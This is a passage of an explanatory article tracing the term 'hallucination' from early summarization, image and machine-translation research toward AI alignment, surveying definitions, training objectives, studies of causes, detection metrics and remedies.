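# How the concept of hallucination moved from text summarization research into AI alignment

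## The word and the basic concepts

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is fluent output that is unsupported or false, such as a translation unrelated to the original sentence or a chatbot's confident account of a book that doesn't exist. Researchers first worried about hallucinations in systems that translate or summarize a given text. The word then spread to chatbots that answer without a source text, and from there into AI alignment, the field concerned with getting a model to act as its users or developers intend.

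The standard for what counts as a hallucination changed as the term spread. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023. They found 333 that define the term for language models, but the papers share no common definition, and some of the characteristics they list contradict one another. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These differences matter because people choose a remedy based on how they define the fault, and a remedy for one fault can leave another unfixed.

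### An invented example

In this invented example, a reporter writes that Mayor Dorn has announced a 4-million-euro bridge, which the council approved. The council did approve the bridge, but it costs 5 million euros. The article leaves out Dorn's age, which is 58. A user pastes the article into a language model and asks for a summary that includes the mayor's age. The model might produce any of the following five outputs.

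| Output | Compared with the article | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| "the council rejected it" | contradicts it | false |
| "Dorn, 58" | unsupported | true |
| "Dorn, 63" | unsupported | false |
| "costs 4 million" | supported | false |
| "the article does not give her age" | correct | correct, but gives no age |

Anyone who compares the output with the article will count the top three rows as hallucinations, perhaps calling the contradiction intrinsic and the unsupported additions extrinsic. Someone who compares it with the world will accept "Dorn, 58" and object to "costs 4 million" instead. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses *faithfulness* for agreement with the source, the text the model has to work from, and *factuality* for agreement with the world. It adds that other researchers have treated the source itself as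 the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

Two other standards do not fit in the table because they cannot be checked against the article or the world. The first is what the user wanted. A lawyer checking what the newspaper printed wants "4 million", while a taxpayer wants 5 million. The second is what the model stored from its training. A model that prints "Dorn, 63" might have no information about her, or it might hold the correct age in some usable form and print a different number anyway. The user cannot tell these cases apart from the output, and even "Dorn, 58" might be correct only by chance.

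The complaint that a model hallucinates leaves open what the output should agree with, why it doesn't, and what would count as a fix. People often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled. Explaining the cause requires some account of how these models work.

### How developers train a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same process produces summaries, translations and chat replies.

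The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the first stage and usually much the largest, developers take an enormous body of text and adjust the model's parameters, θ, so as to raise the quantity

Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the sum, over every position t, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did in fact come next. This is *maximum-likelihood training*. Say that a page in the collection contains the phrase "Mayor Dorn, 58, announced". If the model gives "58" a probability of 0.02 at that point, the penalty is 3.9 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.02). At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is only 0.7, so training pushes the probability up. It would push just as hard towards "63" if the writer of the page had got the age wrong. Truth enters this objective only indirectly, to the extent that people write true things.

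Now suppose that no page in the collection mentions Dorn's age. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows such a phrase, so a well-trained model will spread its probability over the usual ages of mayors, a few percent each. That spread fairly represents ignorance of Dorn's age, but the reader never sees it. The program draws one number from it and prints "Dorn, 63", which looks like any sentence based on a fact. "Age unknown" will get little probability, because reporters who don't know a mayor's age tend to look it up or leave it out, and seldom write that they don't know it.

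Translation and summarization systems learn from pairs of a source x and an output y that a person wrote for it. Training raises log p_θ(y | x), the log probability that the model assigns to y given x. This rewards resemblance to what the person wrote, but no separate term checks y against x. Ji and colleagues note that early critics of likelihood maximization complained instead that it could produce text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. The main problem with hallucinated text is that it reads well, so it is harder to spot than those faults.

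A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they give it example answers, commonly with the same likelihood objective as before. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they ask people which of two or more outputs they prefer, fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is a tool of alignment in the sense given above because developers use it to train the model toward what people want from it, whereas pretraining fits the model to what people have written. However, a rater who cannot check Dorn's age may well prefer a summary that includes "63" to one that marks her age as missing.

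*Abstention* means admitting the gap by declining to answer, either with "I don't know" or, as in the bottom row of the table, with a remark about what the article lacks. Sensible abstention depends on *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct. The model that spreads its probability over forty plausible ages may be well calibrated and still print a wrong age nearly every time. Calibration helps only if something in the system turns low confidence into a different output.

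Some writers object to the word. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu trace its appeal to the analogy with human psychiatry. Pearson's *Why “Hallucination”?* (2024) takes up their argument that the analogy presents errors as lapses in a system that otherwise reports reality, when all of its output is generated to sound right. Next-token prediction partly supports their argument, since the same procedure produces both "58" and "63". But if Dorn's age appeared often in the training data, the model will give "58" a far higher probability than nearby numbers, and developers can use that difference. Maleki and colleagues report a separate objection from psychiatry by Østergaard and colleagues, who call the word a misnomer, because a model has no senses to deceive, and say it stigmatizes people with schizophrenia.

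Different fixes would affect different statements in the table. A filter that deletes whatever the article does not support will remove both ages and the council's vote, but will keep "costs 4 million", which the article supports. A check against the city's records will catch the price but keep "Dorn, 58", which does not help an editor who wants only what the article contains. Training the model to abstain when it is unsure of an age may remove "63", but will not prevent "the council rejected it" if that error came from misreading a sentence in the article. A developer who gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else will see no gain when the model leaves the age blank instead of writing "63".

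### Where the word came from

The English verb "hallucinate" meant "to be mistaken" before it meant seeing what is not there. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023) cites a 1540 example of the older sense, from a satirical poem whose author hopes that readers will not "hallucinate" in the labyrinths of his verse. The later sense appears in 1646, in the writing of the physician Thomas Browne. The chatbot sense is arguably closer to the older one.

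Computer scientists who worked on images used the word in its sense of seeing visions, and they used it to describe something useful. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a neural network that would clean up noisy fingerprints. He planned to first get a network to produce clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a stage he called "hallucination", and then modify it so that a real, smudged print would evoke a clean pattern close to it. He thought the network had to have the right "vocabulary" of outputs before it could be made to produce the right output. He did not arrive at a satisfactory network for two-dimensional prints.

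The best-known work of this kind is by Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*. Faces in surveillance footage are often tiny, and the two set out to enlarge them. Given a small image I, their algorithm looks for the large image G that minimizes

−ln Pr(I | G) − ln Pr(G).

The left-hand term penalizes any G whose pixels do not average down to the small image. The right-hand term penalizes any G that does not look like a face in its fine detail. To choose that detail, the algorithm finds, for each point in the image, the training face that most resembles the input around that point at a coarse scale, and copies the fine gradients from that face. In a test on 100 faces, enlarged fourfold in each direction, the method almost always beat ordinary interpolation once it had about 5,000 training images. It also built a 96-by-128-pixel face from three slightly shifted copies of a 12-by-16-pixel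 one, including eyes for which the input held almost no evidence. On a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the method did worse than interpolation.

In the bridge article's terms, Baker and Kanade penalized contradictions of the source but produced additions to it. They acknowledged that "no new information has been added" to the enlarged faces, but expected that a person asked whether they had seen the face before would be "much more confident" with the large image, and they listed this among the benefits. Readers familiar with the later literature on chatbots may find the passage uncomfortable.

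The word also came to mean an error within computer vision. Ji and colleagues describe how researchers on image captioning and object detection began to use it for objects that a system reports but that are not in the picture. The two senses differ in whether the added content is wanted, and *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) still includes both, treating hallucination as an asset when the task is to generate an image and as a defect when the task is to perceive one.

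Sources disagree about who first used the word for text. Ji and colleagues state that the term first appeared in computer vision, with Baker and Kanade, but that cannot be right for computing as a whole, because Mjolsness had already used it in a thesis submitted in September 1985. Ben Zimmer, the linguist of *The Wall Street Journal*, pointed to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, about a model that made up plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* traces the term to the modelling of biological neurons in the 1970s. Maleki and colleagues trace it to 2017 papers on fluent but unrelated translations, though the passages they quote describe the fault without using the word.

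The earliest text found so far is Tait's Cambridge doctoral dissertation of December 1982, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, which Pearson cites to correct Zimmer. Tait had written a program that summarized short texts using stored predictions about what texts on a given topic usually contain. An earlier program, FRUMP, also relied on expectations. In the passage Pearson quotes, Tait complains that FRUMP would find "a text which fits its expectations, regardless of what the input text actually says", and he calls this the "hallucination of matches". A program with a stored expectation that councils vote down expensive bridges might well report that the council had rejected Dorn's bridge.

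Tait was bothered that the program gave no sign of having had any difficulty with the text. He thought it would probably be better if the program produced no analysis and indicated that it could not process the input. This is abstention, which became a large topic in work on chatbots some forty years later.

Tait's is the earliest use of "hallucination" for text that Pearson found, but an older one may exist in some other technical report. Pearson also doesn't show that later researchers got the word from Tait; by his account, computer scientists coined it more than once. The present usage may have started in machine translation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces what it calls the original notion to a 2019 paper on neural machine translation by Lee and colleagues, who used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text.

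## Machine translation: fluent output unrelated to the source

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) describe a German-to-English model that translated a sentence about mobile phones as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The model began its translation of a sentence about a camper van with the same words. The English is fluent, so a reader who knows no German would see nothing wrong with it.

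Translation researchers use "hallucination" to mean a translation, usually fluent, that has little or no connection to the source sentence. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, place hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors. They are also rare. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier rates of 0.2 to 2 percent on text similar to a system's training data, and they expected a strong model's rate on clean text to be at the low end.

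Translation hallucinations are judged against the source, but only gross departures from it count. If a system translates the bridge article into German and changes "4 million" to "5 million", the result is true but unfaithful to the source, yet Guerreiro and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. They class wrong names and dates as ordinary mistranslations because these errors badly render something in the source. By that rule, none of the five outputs about Mayor Dorn is a hallucination, because each is recognizably about her or her bridge. For the same reason, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes translation hallucinations from those in summarization and question answering.

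The boundary is still hard to draw. Two professional translators labelled the same 400 outputs for Guerreiro and colleagues. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were fully detached from the source (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on which were "strongly" but not fully detached (0.45).

### Setting off a hallucination with one token

A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numerical vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation token by token. At each step, a mechanism called attention sets the weight of each source vector. The decoder is in effect a language model with access to the source, so it can still write good English if that access fails.

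Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that they could produce translations "completely untethered from the source material" on purpose, by inserting a single token into the source sentence. (Later papers cite this work as Lee and colleagues, after another of its authors, Katherine Lee.)

To count hallucinations, they translated each sentence, set aside those that the model already translated badly, inserted a token into the rest and translated them again. They then compared the new translation with the old one using a version of BLEU, the usual automatic score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives the weights of this version. Leaving aside BLEU's penalty for short output, the score is

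p₁^0.8 · p₂^0.2,

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the comparison text, and p₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words. A score of 0.01 or less counted as a hallucination. By this formula a ten-word output that shares just one pair of adjacent words with the comparison text scores about 0.18, so the threshold in practice demands that the two translations have no such pair in common. The test never looks at the source. It infers that the second translation is unrelated to the source from the fact that it is unrelated to a good first translation.

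The available figures come second-hand from *Hallucination*, an undated summary on a personal website. It reports that insertions set off hallucinations in 73 percent of the sentences in a German-English test set when the decoder always took the most probable next token, and in 48 percent with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations going at once. The figure was about 15 percent for a small Transformer, the newer design on which today's language models build. These are not failure rates for ordinary use. In the version of the procedure that Raunak and colleagues print, the program tries many tokens on each sentence and counts the sentence if any of them causes a hallucination. On that reading, 73 percent is the share of sentences for which a search can find at least one such token.

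Inserting a token at the beginning of the sentence seems to do the most harm. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) found that a placeholder for an unknown word damaged translations less the later it came in the sentence. It also found that a common token did less damage than the placeholder, whereas *Hallucination* describes a common token at the start as the most reliable trigger. The most harmful kind of token may therefore differ between models.

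The most effective remedy was adding altered copies of the training sentences to the training data. Agarwal and colleagues report that this reduced hallucinations significantly. According to the website, it helped mainly against the kinds of token and the positions used in those copies.

### Memorized sentences and mismatched training pairs

Because ordinary users seldom insert stray tokens on purpose, Raunak and colleagues separated hallucinations under perturbation, which follow a small change to the input, from natural hallucinations, which occur without one. They divided the natural kind into detached output, which is fluent but unrelated to the source, and oscillatory output, which repeats itself. One of their models translated a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas into rambling text about the United States that includes "but has been in the same position as the us".

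They traced hallucinations under perturbation to memorization. A theory by Vitaly Feldman holds that data contain a long tail of rare, odd examples, and that a model may have to memorize some of them to do well on others like them. To measure this, Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on random subsets of about 101,000 sentence pairs, out of 160,000. For each pair i they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not:

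mem(i) = E[M | i in the training set] − E[M | i left out],

where M is a score for the translation of i and E is the average over models. A high value means that a model translates the sentence well only if the sentence was in its training data. The German for "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" ("mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam") had a value of 0.94.

They then took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common tokens in front of each sentence. At least one token set off a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences, but in only 1 of the others. The gap was smaller when M was the share of translations that matched the reference exactly, with counts of 8 and 4. The memorized sentences had the higher count under all three scores they tried, which makes the link between memorization and hallucination fairly convincing for this small dataset.

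Raunak and colleagues suspected that bad training data caused natural hallucinations. Developers collect much of their parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) by automatically matching text on the web, and some of the pairs do not match. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12 percent of the total, in four arrangements, then had each model translate 21 German sentences. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

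| Mismatched pairs added | Translations of the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| none | no hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated target | 7 hallucinations, none copied from the training data |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 unrelated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copies of a training target |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 unrelated targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 mismatched pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | the memorized wrong targets |

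In the bottom two arrangements, the mismatched sources included the test sentences, so wrong output is unsurprising. The arrangement with shared targets is more informative because its training data did not include the 21 test sentences. The model translated one of them, about an unpleasant situation, as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

The average quality score hardly changed. On a normal test set, the clean model had a BLEU score of 33.65 out of 100 and the four others scored between 33.26 and 34.03, so a developer who looked only at this score would not notice the damage. Twenty-one sentences are a small sample, though, and hallucinations were less frequent when the same team trained models to translate from English to German.

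Bad pairs can also spread from one model to the next through back-translation, in which developers run a translation model over ordinary text to make extra training pairs for another model. When Raunak and colleagues did this with a million English sentences, they automatically estimated 7,280 hallucinations from the model trained with shared targets and 12 from the one trained on repeated identical pairs.

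Guerreiro and colleagues later checked whether detached translations are copies of training sentences when nobody has planted such sentences in the training data. Only 4 of 44 distinct, fully detached translations were exact copies. The rest contained long stretches that were frequent in the training data, so there is still a link to memorization, but a weaker one.

### Exposure bias

Another explanation is exposure bias, a mismatch between how the decoder is trained and how it is used. In maximum-likelihood training, the decoder predicts each token using the preceding tokens of a human translation, but in use it has to rely on its own earlier output, which may contain errors. A decoder that has only continued correct text may rely too much on the words already written and too little on the source.

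Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on software texts, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Given a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, one model produced "Do not drive or use machines." The words "Do not" fit the verse, but the rest is what a medicine leaflet would say.

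Annotators judged 33 to 35 percent of the translations on the unfamiliar subjects to be hallucinations, against 1 to 2 percent on medical text. Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further with minimum risk training, which lowers

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x; θ) Δ(ỹ, y).

Here ỹ is a complete translation that the model has generated for the source x, and Δ measures how far it falls short of the human translation y. Because the model learns from its own output, the mismatch between training and use disappears. The hallucination rate on unfamiliar subjects fell from 35 to 29 percent in one version of the model and from 33 to 26 percent in another.

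For each test sentence, they also compared the model's probabilities for the tokens of the correct translation with its probabilities for the tokens of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equal, so a decoder that starts wrongly can continue with unrelated text at little loss of probability. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the correct translation and the random sentence.

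Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is "partially to blame", and their evidence supports only that limited claim. Most of the hallucinations remained after the extra training, and some of the improvement may have come from the fact that minimum risk training scores whole sentences instead of single tokens. Unexpectedly, hallucinations in one model rose from 27 to 39 percent when the decoder considered 50 candidates at a time instead of one. The probabilities still help to explain this, because a wider search keeps candidates that score poorly at the beginning, and their scores can recover later. By contrast, the website reports that beam search helped with inserted tokens.

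A simpler countermeasure trains the decoder to continue from flawed text by replacing some of the correct preceding tokens with random ones. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaced 10 percent of the preceding tokens.

### Finding hallucinations in ordinary translations

Inserted tokens, planted errors and unfamiliar subjects all make hallucinations more common. Guerreiro and colleagues wanted to study hallucinations that occur without them. They trained a model on German-English news data and had it translate about 1.3 million other sentences from the same collection, after filtering out badly matched pairs. To find the few hallucinations, they ranked the translations with several automatic detectors. They gave professional translators 3,415 translations, made up of the worst-ranked from each detector and some ranked somewhat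 better.

The translators marked 2,048 translations as correct, 1,073 as containing lesser errors and 294 as hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Hallucinations made up 9 percent of the sample, but this is not their rate in normal use, because the sample consists of suspicious cases. The 294 hallucinations are about 0.02 percent of all 1.3 million sentences, which is a minimum because the detectors may have missed others.

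Most of the purpose-built detectors did poorly. A test for repeated phrases raised no false alarms, but it found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory translations. Nearly all the translations in which the decoder directed its attention to the end-of-sentence marker were correct, although researchers had believed this pattern meant that the decoder was no longer using the source. Measuring overlap with a human translation worked no better. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) had applied the 0.01 threshold to this overlap to find natural hallucinations, but a similar cut-off of 1 percent, on a score that compares character sequences, flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million translations.

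The best detector that needed no human translation was the model's own confidence,

(1/L) Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x; θ),

which is the average log probability of the L tokens in the translation. It did about as well as COMET, a trained scoring model that has a human translation to compare with. The decoder computes these probabilities anyway, so the warning was there all along, but nothing in an ordinary translation system acts on it.

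Guerreiro and colleagues built DeHallucinator, which generates ten more translations when confidence is low, each with random parts of the network switched off. It keeps the one that scores highest on a version of COMET that needs no human translation. In a test on 200 flagged translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33 to 85 percent and hallucinations fell to about a third. The new translation of the sentence about mobile phones describes phones that do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing", which is clumsy but recognizable.

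The researchers infer that most hallucinations are "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. But the hallucinations fully detached from the source were the hardest to repair, which is consistent with their coming partly from memorized text. The study covers one language pair and one fairly small model.

### Captions that name absent objects

In image captioning, the source is a picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on a phone that a model described as sitting on a bench, though the photograph shows no bench. A single absent object counts as a hallucination even if the rest of the caption is accurate, which is a stricter standard than in translation. The paper's measure, CHAIR, is either the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated or the share of captions that contain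 a hallucinated object. It covers 80 kinds of object. On a standard test set, 7.4 to 17.7 percent of captions named something absent. The models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that a language model would make without seeing the image, such as adding a fork to a plate of food. The caption with the bench scored higher than an accurate one, 0.87 to 0.54, on CIDEr, a common measure of similarity to human captions. When developers trained models to maximize CIDEr, hallucinations often increased, in one model from 8.4 to 13.6 percent of captions. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalize absent objects enough.

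### What counted as a fix

Translation researchers looked for the fault, and its remedies, somewhere between the source sentence and the output. To address hallucinations caused by mismatched training pairs, Raunak and colleagues recommend filters that remove such pairs and training methods that give suspicious pairs less weight. They did not test any of these, though other researchers had tried one of the training methods on noisy reference summaries. Training on deliberately altered sentences makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, and minimum risk training makes it less dependent on its own earlier words. Detecting and re-translating faulty output catches some of the failures without changing the model.

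None of these remedies requires the model to have knowledge of the world. A German translation of "costs 4 million" can be correct even though the bridge costs 5 million, and a bilingual checker can confirm that the translation is correct without having heard of Mayor Dorn.

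## Summarization: content the source document does not support

Summarization researchers also judge output against its source, and they are as strict as the researchers who study image captions. They count a summary as a hallucination if it contains even one word that the source does not support.

The problem arises mainly in abstractive summarization, in which a system writes its own sentences instead of copying them from the document. Cao, Wei and colleagues believed that *Faithful to the Original* (2017) was the first study of whether abstractive summaries are faithful. They examined a system that turned the opening sentence of a news article into a headline. One opening sentence reported that the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a scheme to return refugees to northwest Bosnia, but the system wrote that the agency had "pulled out of bosnia". Nearly 30 percent of the system's headlines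 contained invented facts, which the researchers called "fake" rather than hallucinated.

### Hallucinations in one-sentence news summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced definitions that later summarization papers adopted. The paper counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

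An *intrinsic hallucination* misrepresents material from the document. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system's summary of it began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article did not say that Khan had been mayor. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something that the document does not contain, as when another system called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

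The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from its test set and compared the journalists' summaries with those of four systems. They dropped a fifth system, based on GPT, because it scored poorly on automatic metrics. The figures below are percentages of the 500 summaries.

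| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful, or judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network that also uses the article's topics | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer that starts from BERT, a pretrained model | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
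| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed |

Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, with instructions to ignore its general quality, highlight every unsupported span and label it intrinsic or extrinsic. The table counts a summary as hallucinated only if all three agreed on at least one word, so a looser rule would give higher figures. The percentages imply about 1,530 hallucinated summaries from the four systems, but Maynez and colleagues sent 1,869 of the 2,000 on to the next stage, presumably because one annotator's mark was enough.

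In that stage, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each hallucinated summary was true. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their detailed results show that 2.2 to 6.6 percent of all summaries, depending on the system, contained true extrinsic hallucinations. As a share of only the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, that is 3 to 10 percent, or about 6 percent for the four systems together. The claim therefore holds overall, but the erroneous share for the system based on BERT was slightly lower, at 89.7 percent.

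The annotators judged whole summaries, so one false detail was enough to make a summary count as not factual, however many true details it added. The GPT system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of the Goldsmith article but also invented a member of parliament called "Zac Goldwin", and Maynez and colleagues class the summary as not factual. The "over 90 percent" figure is therefore the share of summaries with at least one problem, and it gives little indication of how many individual additions were false.

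Later papers misquote these results. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) states that 64.1 percent of the BERT-based system's summaries contain hallucinations, but that figure covers only extrinsic hallucinations, and the total is 73.1 percent. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, cite Maynez and colleagues for hallucinations in "over 30%" of summaries, but every system in that study exceeded 70 percent. The only total slightly above 30 percent is the 34.7 percent of BERT-based summaries that were faithful or true, which is nearly the opposite of a hallucination rate. A more likely source is the "nearly 30%" that Cao, Wei and colleagues found in headlines, since other papers often quote it next to the results of Maynez and colleagues.

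Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the task. Ji and colleagues report that another team found hallucinated content in 25 percent of summaries from three systems. XSum is an unusually hard case because of how its summaries were produced.

### Learning to add from human summaries

The reference summary in XSum is the sentence that introduces the BBC article. Journalists use that sentence to say who someone is and where something happened, and they may not repeat these details further down. As a result, 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries contain something that the rest of the article does not support. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the same 500 summaries and found unsupported names and other entities in 35.9 percent and unsupported numbers in 18.2 percent.

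Maximum-likelihood training on summaries that add details missing from the source teaches a system to add such details too. If journalists' summaries often give a mayor's age that the article leaves out, the system learns to include an age, and it will tend to supply one even for a mayor who does not appear in its training data.

The systems can also learn the facts themselves this way. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries stay closer to the article. The XSum model assigned a high probability to many true but unsupported names and numbers, while the other model assigned them a very low one. For the names and numbers with the largest difference in probability, the researchers looked up the ten most similar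 articles in each collection. The name or number appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail articles.

Imitation explains extrinsic hallucinations much better than intrinsic ones. Only 7.4 percent of the journalists' summaries had intrinsic hallucinations, compared with 17 to 20 percent of the systems' summaries. Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' poor understanding of the document as a whole. Pretraining helped somewhat, since the Transformer initialized from BERT had fewer hallucinations of both kinds than the one trained only on XSum.

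### True but unsupported additions

By these definitions, "Dorn, 58" is an extrinsic hallucination although it is true, and "costs 4 million" is not a hallucination although it is false.

The truth check would not have caught the wrong price either. It covered only summaries that annotators had already marked as unfaithful, and Maynez and colleagues counted every faithful summary as factual. The annotators also had to reject any summary that contradicted its article, so a summary with the correct price of 5 million would have failed on both faithfulness and truth.

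Maynez and colleagues argue that a system may include hallucinations such as "Dorn, 58" if they lead to better summaries and are factual given the document and background knowledge. A good sports report, for example, draws on an understanding of the game. They also report that the field had reached no consensus on this.

Cao, Dong and Cheung defend true additions more strongly, arguing that they help readers follow a summary. In one of their examples, an article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries of XSum articles by BART, a newer pretrained model. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Of the rest, 441 were unsupported but true, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 55 misrepresented the article.

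About half of the additions were therefore true, which seems to contradict the finding that over 90 percent were erroneous. Much of the gap may arise because Cao, Dong and Cheung judged each name or number separately, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted a whole summary as erroneous if it contained a single error. BART may also have learned more facts than the older systems.

Cao, Wei and colleagues take the stricter view that a summary must agree with the facts in the source, because one that doesn't can mislead readers about what the original says. A strict rule is also easier to enforce, because anyone who has the article can check the summary against it. If true additions were allowed, someone would have to check each one against other sources. When about half of the additions are false, a reader can't rely on any of them without looking it up.

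Cao, Dong and Cheung tried to automate that check. For each entity e in a summary, they compare two probabilities,

p_prior(e) = P(e | c) and p_post(e) = P(e | c, S),

where c is the rest of the summary and S is the article. False additions tend to have low values for both, since neither the wording nor the article gives any reason to expect them. A true addition can have a high p_post even though the article does not contain it. If the model has seen other summaries about Dorn, for instance, an article that identifies her may be enough to make "58" likely.

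A classifier that used these two probabilities, along with whether the entity appears in the article, correctly labeled 91 percent of entities as true or false. Checking only whether the entity appears in the article was 81 percent accurate. But when the classifier had to sort entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it recognized only 56 percent of the false ones and put the other 44 percent in one of the first two categories.

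### Measuring faithfulness automatically

Because human annotation is slow and expensive, most researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. BERTScore compares the same two texts by how similar their words are in meaning. Neither metric uses the article, so if the journalist's reference summary includes "Dorn, 58", a system scores higher by including it too, even if the article doesn't support it.

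Maynez and colleagues tested two alternatives that do use the article. An *entailment* check tests whether the summary must be true if the article is. They trained a version of BERT on pairs of sentences to recognize this relation, then used it to estimate the probability that the article entails the summary. A *question-answering* check generates questions from the summary, has a model answer them from the article, and compares the answers with those in the summary. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the human judgments, where 1 means the two rank the summaries in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

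| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE (single words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment did best, though its correlation of 0.431 is only moderate. Entailment scores are also easy to exploit. A system that copied an article's first sentence would get an excellent score, because the article entails that sentence. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using entailment together with a measure such as ROUGE.

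Question answering did badly partly because a hallucinated summary can produce questions that don't test the hallucinated content. One system wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the article.

### Remedies

If the fault is unsupported content, the obvious remedies are to stop teaching systems to add it, to reject summaries that contain it, or to edit it out. Researchers tried all of these. (Training on human preferences between summaries came from alignment research.)

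Loss truncation, one technique for filtering references, drops the training examples that the model predicts least accurately, since a reference with many unsupported details is hard to predict from its article. In tests by Cao, Dong and Cheung, dropping 70 percent of the data reduced the share of entities absent from the article only from 42.0 to 40.6 percent. FEQA, a question-answering score, rose from 25.9 to 26.7, and a measure that checks grammatical relations against the article rose from 34.6 to 38.8. ROUGE fell from 45.1 to 42.7, as expected when the references used for scoring still contain the unsupported details.

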